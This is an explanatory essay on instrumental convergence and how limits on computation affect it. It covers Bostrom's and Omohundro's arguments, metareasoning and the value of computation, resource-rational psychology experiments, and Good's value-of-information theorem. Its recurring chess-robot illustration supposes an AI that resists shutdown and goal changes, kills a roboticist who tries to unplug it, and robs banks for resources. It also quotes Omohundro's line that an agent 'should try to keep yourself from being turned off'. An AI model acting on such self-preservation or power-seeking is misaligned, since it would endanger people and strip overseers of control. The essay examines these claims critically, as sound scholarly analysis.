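# How limits on computation change the instrumental goals of capable agents

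## What is the claim that capable agents share instrumental goals?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else the agent values. Staying in existence, learning about the world and gathering resources seem to help with nearly all final goals. Philosophers and computer scientists mostly discuss the claim in connection with artificial intelligence, because it offers a way to predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goals. The usual arguments describe an agent that works out its best plan without spending any time or money. Real agents need both to think, and it is not obvious how much of the argument still holds for them.

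### The chess robot

The standard illustration, from computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only final goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't win games while unplugged, so staying plugged in becomes an instrumental goal. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes one too, since nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder. The robot also has reason to keep backup copies of its data, and to resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has reason to improve its search algorithms,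 because it would make the improvement once and benefit for as long as it plays.

Almost any goal that takes time and equipment would lead to the same tendencies as the goal of playing chess does in this story. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

### Bostrom's thesis and his list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name and wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so those things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have reason to file their tax returns whatever else they want in life, for example, but nobody would call that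 a drive.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, preserving one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. People often repeat the list without his qualifications, several of which concern what an agent must give up to pursue these goals.

Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal reaches into the future, because the agent can then be around to help. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Goal preservation rests on a similar thought: an agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them later. Yet Bostrom allows that an agent might discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part cost more than it was ever likely to be worth. (Others dispute this entry altogether. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,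 argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

Cognitive enhancement, in which Bostrom includes gaining information, improves an agent's decisions. But an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and an agent might prefer to have less knowledge when that saves time, effort or storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology is likewise worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to obtain it and learn to use it.

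Bostrom makes a stronger claim about acquiring resources, at least for an agent advanced enough to do it easily. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, to check the count again and again, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything relevant and it had nothing better to do. If each check uses up something the agent values, it will eventually stop checking.

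The phrase "a wide range of final goals" cannot mean all final goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or upgrading its own mind would only delay the delivery. Gallow also proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So the thesis has to be about what an agent is likely to pursue when we don't know its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue. He finds some truth in the claim that power is such a goal, but doubts how much the claim helps with prediction, since we often cannot rank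 an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants.

### The ideal agent and the price of being one

Tarsney assumes that his agent maximises expected utility, and he acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. Utility is a number representing how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each.

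Suppose the chess robot will win 100 more games if nobody unplugs it and none if somebody does, and that it can secure its plug by giving up two games' worth of playing time. If the chance of unplugging is 10 per cent, ignoring the plug has an expected utility of 90 wins and guarding it has 98, so guarding is better. If the chance is 1 per cent, ignoring the plug is better, because its expected utility rises to 99 wins.

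An ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility and needs no time to compute it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian call this perfect rationality. They point out that choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. They distinguish perfect rationality from the weaker property of eventually computing the right action. A chess program with this weaker property may still take 10^50 times too long to find the right move, and so lose on time.

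Omohundro has put the ideal agent's rule into a formula. At each time *t*, from 1 to *N*, the agent receives a sensation *S_t* and then chooses an action *A_t*. In shortened notation, the rational action, marked with an *R*, is

$$A_t^R=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\sigma}U(\sigma)\,P(\sigma\mid\alpha,a,\rho)$$

Here *a* is a candidate action, and *σ* is a complete sequence of sensations, from the first time step to the last, that begins with the ones the agent has already received. *U* is the utility of that sequence, and *P* is its probability given the actions already taken (*α*), the candidate action, and the actions still to come (*ρ*). For each candidate, the agent multiplies the utility of every sequence that could still occur by that sequence's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the candidate with the largest total. The later actions in *ρ* have to be rational too, and what the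 agent should do now depends on what it would do later, after each thing it might sense in between. The agent therefore needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies its action in each situation.

Omohundro estimates that a straightforward calculation takes about *N·S^N·A^N* steps, where *S* and *A* now stand for the number of possible sensations and possible actions. A small case shows roughly where this comes from. With two actions, two sensations and two time steps, there are four possible sequences of actions and four of sensations. These make 16 pairings, each two steps long, for a total of 32 steps. The next example keeps the two actions and two sensations but has the agent look further ahead, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

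| Time steps (*N*) | Steps of calculation | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 million | a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | about 22 trillion | about 6 hours |
| 30 | about 3.5 × 10^19 | about 1,100 years |
| 40 | about 4.8 × 10^25 | about 1.5 billion years |

Each extra time step multiplies the work by a little more than four, even though this agent only chooses between two buttons and sees one of two lights. In the same 1,100 years, a machine a thousand times faster would get only from 30 time steps to 34.

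The estimate is for the direct method, and some problems have shortcuts. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) contrasts Nim with chess. A Nim player can write the number of matches in each pile in binary, count the ones in each column, and tell at once who is winning. Chess has no known rule of that kind. Shannon estimated that a machine would need to examine about 10^120 variations to find a perfect first move, which would take "over 10^90 years" at one variation per microsecond. (His figures actually give about 10^106 years.) He remarks that if two players had unlimited intellects, they would look at the pieces, and then one of them would resign or offer a draw.

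### Too little evidence, too few options, too little computation

An agent can do worse than it might for reasons unrelated to how much it can compute, and these should be distinguished from limits on computation.

An ideal agent may lack evidence. Russell and Subramanian note that it maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, which can be badly incomplete. Shannon's example of a game without full information is Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces, however long they think.

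An agent may lack the options to pursue an instrumental goal. A chess program that can only output legal moves cannot stop anyone from unplugging it, however long it deliberates and however well it understands its situation. This is one sensible reason to doubt that the chess robot describes actual chess programs, but the limit comes from the actions available to the program and applies equally to fast and slow programs.

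Or it may lack computation, as in ordinary chess, where both players see the whole board and know all the rules but still cannot tell who is winning. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces work by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a reasoner that knows a program and its programming language but not what the program will output. Standard probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner, because it assumes that an agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

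A bounded agent is one whose computation is limited or uses up resources. We can identify the problems this causes by imagining that the agent has unlimited free computation and seeing which problems disappear. A poker player would still not know which cards the opponent holds, but would immediately know every hand those cards could make. Many agents lack computation, information and options, but even an ideal agent can lack information and options.

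### Useful, worth pursuing, pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the claim about what would help the agent Goal Realization and the claim about what it is likely to do Goal Pursuit, and argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish. There is also an intermediate claim about what the agent has reason to pursue. The three claims are distinct because a useful means may not be worth pursuing, and an agent may never pursue one that is.

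Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. The robot facing a 1 per cent chance of unplugging is in the same position. A safe plug would be worth one game to it, but it would have to give up two games to secure the plug. Gallow complains that saying an agent "will be incentivised" to do something blurs this difference, since it can mean that success would be valuable or that the attempt would be rational, and the first is much easier to show.

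Gallow rejects the answer that a very capable agent would see almost no downside to any action. A downside is just something the agent does not want, so this answer already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right in general, but it has less force for computation than for most downsides, because deliberating delays an agent that wants something soon, whatever that thing is.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* sets out a view that almost everyone accepts, that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. You have such a reason to put up your umbrella if you want to stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or you would rather get wet. Other reasons can still outweigh an instrumental reason. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even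 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who considers one goal at a time will tend to miss these competing reasons.

The remaining step is from having good reason to pursue something to actually pursuing it. For an ideal agent the two are equivalent, because it does whatever has the highest expected utility by definition. This is perhaps why the arguments switch so easily between what an agent should do and what it will do. In 2013 Omohundro wrote that the chess robot "will become a killer". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the argument into advice to an agent that wants to play good chess: "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off".

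A bounded robot can have good reason to guard its plug and still use all its computing time on the next move, without ever comparing the two options. Bostrom similarly thinks an agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons the more intelligent it is, which is why he writes mainly about superintelligence. Omohundro expects the drives to hold almost as strongly for computationally limited systems as for ideal ones, but the chess robot example can't settle whether he is right, because it leaves out the computation the robot would need to work out that it has a plug to protect.

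## What is rational for an agent with limited computation?

A chess robot that never considers that it could be unplugged may be making a mistake, or it may be doing as well as any program could on its hardware. To tell which, we need a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet, unlike the standard for an ideal agent. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed several since the 1950s. These standards differ mainly in whether they apply to the agent's action, the thinking that leads to the action, or the program that does the thinking.

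### A choice among 100 options

Suppose an agent must choose one of 100 options, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The agent already has every fact that determines these values, but computing the value of one option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. Until it computes an option's value, its best estimate is 0.5.

An ideal agent loses nothing by computing, so it knows all 100 values and takes the highest, which on average is 100/101, or 0.990. A bounded agent that imitated it would lose 1 for its 100 evaluations and end up with −0.01 on average. It would do better to choose without evaluating any options, which yields 0.5 on average.

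It could instead evaluate *k* options and take the best of them. The best of *k* such values is *k*/(*k*+1) on average, so the agent's net result is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-0.01k$$

Each extra evaluation adds less than the one before. The ninth raises the expected value of the best option by 0.011, slightly more than the 0.01 subtracted for each evaluation, and the tenth raises it by only 0.009. The net value is therefore highest at *k* = 9, where it is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

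Fixing the number in advance makes no use of what the agent learns on the way. If the first option turns out to be worth 0.97, there is little point in evaluating eight more, and if the first nine are all poor it should carry on. Let *m* be the best value available so far. One more evaluation helps only if its result, *x*, is higher than *m*, so the average improvement is

$$\int_m^1 (x-m)\,dx=\frac{(1-m)^2}{2}$$

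This exceeds 0.01 as long as *m* is below 1 − √0.02, or about 0.859. So the agent should take the first option it finds that is worth at least 0.859. Each evaluation has a 14 per cent chance of finding one, so the agent needs about seven evaluations on average.

| Strategy | Average number of evaluations | Average value of chosen option | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose blindly | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
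| Evaluate all 100 | 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Evaluate 9 and take the best | 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Take the first worth at least 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Take the first worth at least 0.859 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Take the first worth at least 0.95 | 19.9 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Ideal agent | 100, at no cost | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The adaptive rule finds a better option than evaluating the best fixed number of options does, and it takes less work on average. Even a badly chosen threshold of 0.7 does slightly better overall than evaluating nine options.

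### Satisficing

Satisficing is the strategy of taking the first option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon, who named it, argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers have too little time and computing power to find the best option, and that a sensible strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast.

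This saves her a lot of effort, but it doesn't distinguish between a $149 room and a $1 room. She will also turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and perhaps end up in a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality, in which a rational way of deciding can produce an action that looks irrational. The same problem arises with the 100 options, where the agent typically stops at one worth about 0.93, although at least one of the 90 or so it never looked at is almost certainly better.

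The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Simon avoided this paradox by calling behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, and Thorstad reports that most later theorists of bounded rationality have followed him. Thorstad thinks this leaves out too much. For example, many highly intelligent people, told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is good evidence that they know they might be wrong, so the fault may not lie in how they monitor their own thinking, but something has still gone wrong. Thorstad would rather assess the action and the deliberation separately. That seems right for instrumental goals too, because a robot that never guards its plug could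 be deliberating sensibly and still not be doing what it has most reason to do.

Satisficing also doesn't specify how high to aim. An agent that holds out for 0.95 is satisficing just as much as one that holds out for 0.859, but it gets a worse result. Russell and Subramanian say that this line of work calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems but never produced a general account of how a bounded agent ought to be built.

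### Adding thinking to the bill

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard, "type II rationality", which Russell and Subramanian quote as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is that of an ideal agent. Good was thinking partly of chess, where a program must repeatedly decide which lines of play to examine and when to stop and move.

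In the 1980s, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz analyzed how much computation is worthwhile in medical decisions, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. He divided the value of running a reasoning method into the expected utility of the best action the agent can choose afterward and the loss from the reasoning itself, such as a delay in treating the patient. The net value of further computation is the gain in expected utility minus the added loss. A rough method can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis, even when its answer is known to be suboptimal. Horvitz was more critical of simple satisficing methods, which he thought could do much worse than a more careful analysis, especially when the stakes were high.

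Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give a model that shows how strongly the cost of delay can affect the right amount of thinking. Suppose that thinking for *t* seconds yields a decision worth 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), so that its quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Each second costs *c*. The agent should stop when the next moment's gain equals its cost, which happens at

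$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}$$

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds and can expect a net utility of 0.23. If delay reduces utility twice as fast (*c* = 0.08), it should think for only 2.23 seconds and can expect 0.02. Once *c* is as large as *k*, the agent should act without thinking.

### Metareasoning as a decision problem

This model deals with how long to think, but a chess robot must also decide what to think about. Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated it as a decision problem in its own right. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) defines the problem precisely, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a very similar definition.

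The states of this problem are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations plus "stop". Each computation incurs a penalty of *c* and changes the agent's beliefs in a way the agent cannot fully predict. When the agent stops, it takes the ordinary action that looks best given its beliefs. With the 100 options, a belief state is a record of the values found so far, and the agent can evaluate another option or stop.

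The value of a computation follows from comparing two courses. If the agent stops with beliefs *b*, it takes the option with the highest expected utility, and receives on average

$$S(b)=\max_i \mathbb{E}[U_i\mid b]$$

where *U_i* is the utility of option *i*. If it performs computation *C* instead, it pays *c*, arrives at new beliefs *b′*, and carries on from there. Let *V*(*b*) be what it can expect, after costs, if it behaves as well as possible from *b* onwards. Then

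$$V(b)=\max\Big\{S(b),\ \max_C\big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,C]-c\big)\Big\}$$

and the value of computation is the difference between computing and stopping:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(C,b)=\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,C]-c-S(b)$$

The agent should perform the computation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise stop. Because *V*(*b′*) accounts for later computations and their costs, the formula measures the expected improvement in the final decision minus the expected cost of all the computation that leads to it.

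A computation is worth doing only if it might lead, alone or with later ones, to a different choice. The value of thinking about one option therefore depends on the others. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should check A first. Checking B alone wouldn't change its choice, because even 0.25 is better than A's average of 0, but checking A might, because A could be worth 1.5, which is more than B's average of 1. If there is also a third option known to be worth 1, the agent should check B first, because it can take the third option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25. By the same reasoning, how much thought a robot should give its plug depends on what else it could do.

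Thinking about an action also differs from trying it out. Some Go programs choose a move by simulating many games, and decide which move to simulate next with rules designed for a gambler choosing among slot machines. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that programs using these rules therefore too rarely examine moves that look bad, and that the rules don't cover when to stop simulating. The alternatives they derived from the value of computation did better in Go and in simple one-off choices.

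On average, a rational agent doesn't lose more utility by computing than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the utility lost per computation. With the 100 options, this bound is (0.990 − 0.5)/0.01 = 49, well above the seven or so computations that the best rule needs. But there is not always a limit on the number of computations on a particular occasion. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option, losing little utility each time. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. The agent will eventually stop, but by then it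 may have lost more utility than the choice could have been worth.

### Looking one computation ahead

Calculating *V* exactly is usually hopeless, because the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations and every result each might have. The myopic approximation treats each computation as though it were the last. In the formula for the value of computation, it replaces *V*(*b′*) with *S*(*b′*), the value of stopping straight afterwards:

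$$\mathrm{VOC}_{1}(C,b)=\mathbb{E}[S(b')\mid b,C]-c-S(b)$$

The threshold of 0.859 came from this calculation, which compared the gain from one more evaluation with the resources it would use.

The myopic rule fails when no single computation would change the agent's choice but several together might. Suppose the chess robot has a solid move that wins 60 per cent of the time and a sacrifice that wins only if both of the opponent's possible defences fail. Each defence has an even chance of failing, independently of the other, so the sacrifice starts with a 25 per cent chance. Analysing a defence carries a penalty of 0.02 of a win. If the robot analyses one and finds that it fails, the sacrifice's chance rises to 50 per cent, which is still worse than the solid move. Neither analysis alone could change its choice, so under the myopic rule it stops thinking. But if it analyses the second defence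 whenever the first one fails, one time in four it will find that the sacrifice is certain to win and play it instead of the solid move. The average gain is 0.10 of a win, and the average penalty is 0.03.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule calls for more thinking, the optimal policy does too, so the rule's only mistake about stopping is to stop too soon. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule calls for it now and in every belief state the agent could reach by thinking further. The robot's case doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would call for more thinking after one successful analysis. The case of the 100 options does, because the best value found can never go down, so the 0.859 rule is optimal even though it comes from a short-sighted calculation. (The proofs assume that possible results can be listed one by one, so strictly speaking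 the values need rounding to some number of decimal places.)

How much the single-step assumption matters in practice depends on the problem. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call it "untenable in general". Yet their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same evaluation function, and theirs examined significantly fewer positions. The assumption could still cause an agent to miss an instrumental goal. If the benefit of guarding the plug only becomes clear after several steps of reasoning, none of which looks useful alone, a myopic agent will never take the first step.

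### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian object that metareasoning takes time too, and that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. If so, an agent that always performs exactly the right computations is nearly as unattainable as the ideal agent. They propose to judge the agent's program instead. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run would do better on average in the environments the agent may face:

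$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛_*M* is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of possible environments, and *V* is the average utility of the resulting history, weighted by each environment's probability. The ideal agent is the best of all conceivable ways of choosing actions from perceptions, including those that no program could carry out in time. Some program always meets the new standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

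A bounded-optimal program need not do metareasoning. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three ways to read an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second method every time. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program of this kind is always the single highest-quality method that finishes in time. The program also does not need to represent its goal, because the utility function that defines the goal is part of the problem the designer sets.

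Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Perfectly rational players who know how many rounds they will play defect every time. However, Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative outcome can be stable if the players have too little memory for the length of the game. The ideal agent's behaviour in that game is therefore a poor guide to what good bounded agents would do. The example shows that instrumental convergence among ideal agents does not guarantee it among bounded ones. It does not show that convergence fails for bounded agents, because the prisoner's dilemma has a special structure. Omohundro uses a related idea in describing "rationally shaped" systems, whose best design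 changes as they acquire more computing power.

Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational mind as the best mind a given brain could support in a given environment, judged over a whole lifetime. For a single decision they use a simpler version, which picks out the best heuristic, or mental shortcut:

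$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid h]\Big)$$

𝓗_*B* is the set of heuristics that brain *B* can carry out, and *u* is the utility of the judgment or decision that results. The cost term reflects how long the heuristic takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and what else the person could have done with that capacity. Satisficing may be resource-rational, and so may planning with a mental model that leaves out most of the world.

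Lieder and Griffiths's formula resembles Good's type II rationality because both subtract the resources used in thinking from its benefit. But Good's agent looks for the best deliberation each time it faces a decision, while Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have usually found the best heuristic beforehand, so the person only has to use it.

### Deciding how to decide

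An agent that had to find the threshold of 0.859 for itself would have to use computation to do so. If it would otherwise use a threshold of 0.7, the better rule gains it about 0.04 per choice. For an agent that will choose only once, finding the rule is therefore a waste if it takes more computation than four evaluations. But the agent could not know this without estimating the gain, which also takes computation.

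Thorstad describes the resulting regress with the example of saving for retirement. You have to decide how much to save. Before that you could decide how to deliberate about saving, and before that how to choose a method of deliberation, and so on. If each level is part of the problem, it is not clear that the problem has a complete description, or that any action solves it. Each added level also makes the problem less like one that a bounded agent could face, since higher levels take more and more computation to solve and bring less and less benefit.

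One reply is to make the top level of reasoning so quick that the agent doesn't need to deliberate about it. Horvitz and Breese calculate the best thinking time from a short formula. In their example, they assume this calculation takes a constant 0.01 seconds and add that to the total time. This works well when the agent already knows how fast its decisions improve with time and how much it loses by delaying, but it may know neither when the problem is unfamiliar.

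Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it doesn't require the agent to justify its way of thinking. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, and any metareasoning it does counts as part of its running time. The designer still has to find that program, and designers have limits too. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs for simple machines like the mail sorter, but admit that they cannot identify the best chess program for an ordinary computer. The search is easier to justify when the same program will make many decisions, since a threshold that gains 0.04 per choice gains 4 over a hundred choices.

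Lieder and Griffiths give evolution and learning the role that Russell and Subramanian give the designer. Lieder and Griffiths concede that these processes are also limited, so people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and we should not expect their thinking to be perfectly resource-rational.

Other replies to the regress are more mathematical. Some theorists extend the hierarchy of decision problems beyond all its finite levels, to a problem that already includes every way of deliberating about it. Others show that from some level on, further deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that either approach has much to do with real bounded agents, and that doubt seems reasonable.

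The appeal to programs seems sufficient for predicting what an agent will do. A real machine runs the program it has, and enters the regress only if that program makes it. But its behaviour then depends on where the program came from. If the chess robot follows a rule for when to think about its plug, the rule will reflect the situations that its designers foresaw or that the robot encountered in training, and these may not include anyone reaching for the plug.

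### How economically do people think?

Psychologists have tested whether people plan in a resource-rational way by turning the steps of planning into mouse clicks. In the first of four online experiments, 95 participants guided a spider through a web, three moves at a time. Each spot on the web hid a gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, participants could click on spots to reveal their values, starting from the spider and working outwards, but each click made them wait three seconds. The clicks stood for computations, so the researchers could treat the task as a metareasoning problem and calculate the best policy for clicking and stopping, even though the task had more than four billion possible belief states.

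Participants earned on average 0.92 points less per round than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They made 81.5 per cent of their clicks on a path that currently looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. In the second experiment, with 298 participants, the large gains and losses were at the start of each path for some people, at the end for others, and anywhere along it for the rest. The best order in which to look differed between these groups, and people adapted their order to match.

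In the third experiment, 291 participants could click anywhere on the web. When the largest gains and losses were at the far end, they tended to look there first. But when the stakes were the same everywhere, they worked forwards from the spider more than the best policy did. 92.4 per cent of their clicks followed on from a spot they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best policy. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices. The optimal model again predicted their choices best, once it allowed for this habit of working forwards. The myopic approximation was generally bad at both scoring points and predicting what people did.

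These results are good evidence that people adjust what they think about to suit the problem, and weaker evidence that they follow the best policy. The optimal model fitted 45 of the 95 participants best in the first experiment, but a simple rule of exploring the most promising path fitted 41 better. The tasks were also small and predictable. Participants practised them repeatedly and could see everything they had uncovered, so they hardly had to rely on memory.

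A more basic criticism is that almost any behaviour is optimal if a researcher assumes the right costs. In the spider experiments, the researchers fitted the cost of a click to each participant's behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths recommend that when a model's predictions fail, researchers revise their assumptions about people's goals or mental limits and try again, a method that could explain anything if used carelessly. They allow researchers to stop even if people still depart substantially from the model's predictions, provided the researchers have made reasonable attempts to model the limits accurately.

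Lieder and Griffiths partly answer the objection by limiting what they claim. They describe resource rationality as a method for turning assumptions about mental limits into precise models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. Some of its predictions have also failed. They cite work on quick perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, in which people gathered more evidence than the optimal policy would before deciding. The theory can therefore be used to detect when people think too much, not only to justify their thinking too little.

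### Agents built on language models

Software agents built on language models now also have a stopping problem. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes such an agent as a model that observes, reasons and acts in a continuing loop to pursue a goal, and lists runaway resource use among these agents' recurring failures.

Foster traces this failure to operating systems, which can limit the time or memory a program uses but cannot represent what its goal is worth or whether the program is worth continuing. If the program reaches its limit, the system ends it, whether or not that is a good time to stop. Foster argues that computer science needs resource budgets designed for agents that pursue goals, but this is a diagnosis and a research programme, not yet a tested method.

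In the example with 100 options, an agent does worse by relying on an outside limit than by deciding when to stop. If it keeps evaluating until it reaches a limit of 20, it nets about 0.75, because it continues even after finding an option worth 0.97. It could use the value of computation to decide to stop there, but only because it knows how the values are distributed and how much each evaluation subtracts from the net value. An agent looking for a fault in a large program probably won't know how likely another hour's work is to find it. Foster emphasises that nobody has supplied a complete model of the settings these agents work in. They would therefore have to estimate the value of further thinking from experience, and could stop too early or too late if the estimate was wrong.

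## When is more information worth having?

Information appears on most lists of instrumental goals, including Bostrom's, and Tarsney mentions it among the proposed convergent goals. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that evidence an ideal agent can get without using resources never lowers its expected utility, whatever the agent wants. But the proof assumes that reading the evidence and working out what it implies also use no resources, and a bounded agent uses resources on both.

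### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose an action *a* and does not know the true state of the world, *s*. Before choosing, it can make an observation that will have one of several results, *e*. If it chooses without looking, it has to settle on one action for every possible result, so it can expect

$$\max_a\sum_e\sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$$

where *P*(*s*, *e*) is the probability that *s* is the true state and the observation gives result *e*. If it looks first, it can choose a different action after each result, and can expect

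$$\sum_e\max_a\sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$$

Looking before acting is at least as good as acting immediately, because the agent can still take the same action after every result and will switch only when another action is better. Looking is better unless the same action is best after every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that may set a separate tax regime for each American state. The government can't do worse than it would with one national regime, because it could set the same regime in every state.

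The chess robot that faces a 10 per cent chance of being unplugged does best to guard its plug, which gives it 98 expected wins. Suppose it can first look at a maintenance schedule that shows whether anyone is coming. It will then guard the plug only when it needs to and can expect 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 100 = 99.8 wins, so the schedule is worth 1.8 extra wins.

Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made similar arguments before Good, Ramsey in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 article (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

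### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the conditions under which more information is worth having. Looking must not change the state of the world or the available actions. Skyrms's example of breaking this condition is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then take the best action. And it must not treat its own choice as evidence about the state, or it might refuse to look because it expects its later choice to be evidence of a bad state.

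More information can also leave an agent worse off when other agents know it has that information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses a game in which two players each get 2 if neither knows the state. If one player learns the state and the other knows this, the other changes strategy, and the informed player gets at most 1.5.

Ahmed and Salow add a case that involves no other agents. A clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a glance at its hand shows the position only to within one place either way. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or one that returns a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look. Whether a glance provides evidence of this kind is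 disputed, but if it does, free evidence can hurt even an agent that reasons perfectly from it.

Limits on computation break a different assumption, which Good stated himself. Wheeler quotes his condition that "the cost of collecting and using this evidence, although positive, can be ignored". Torsell explains that Good applied this condition even to memory, counting the consultation of a record one already holds as a further observation, which is justified only if its cost is negligible.

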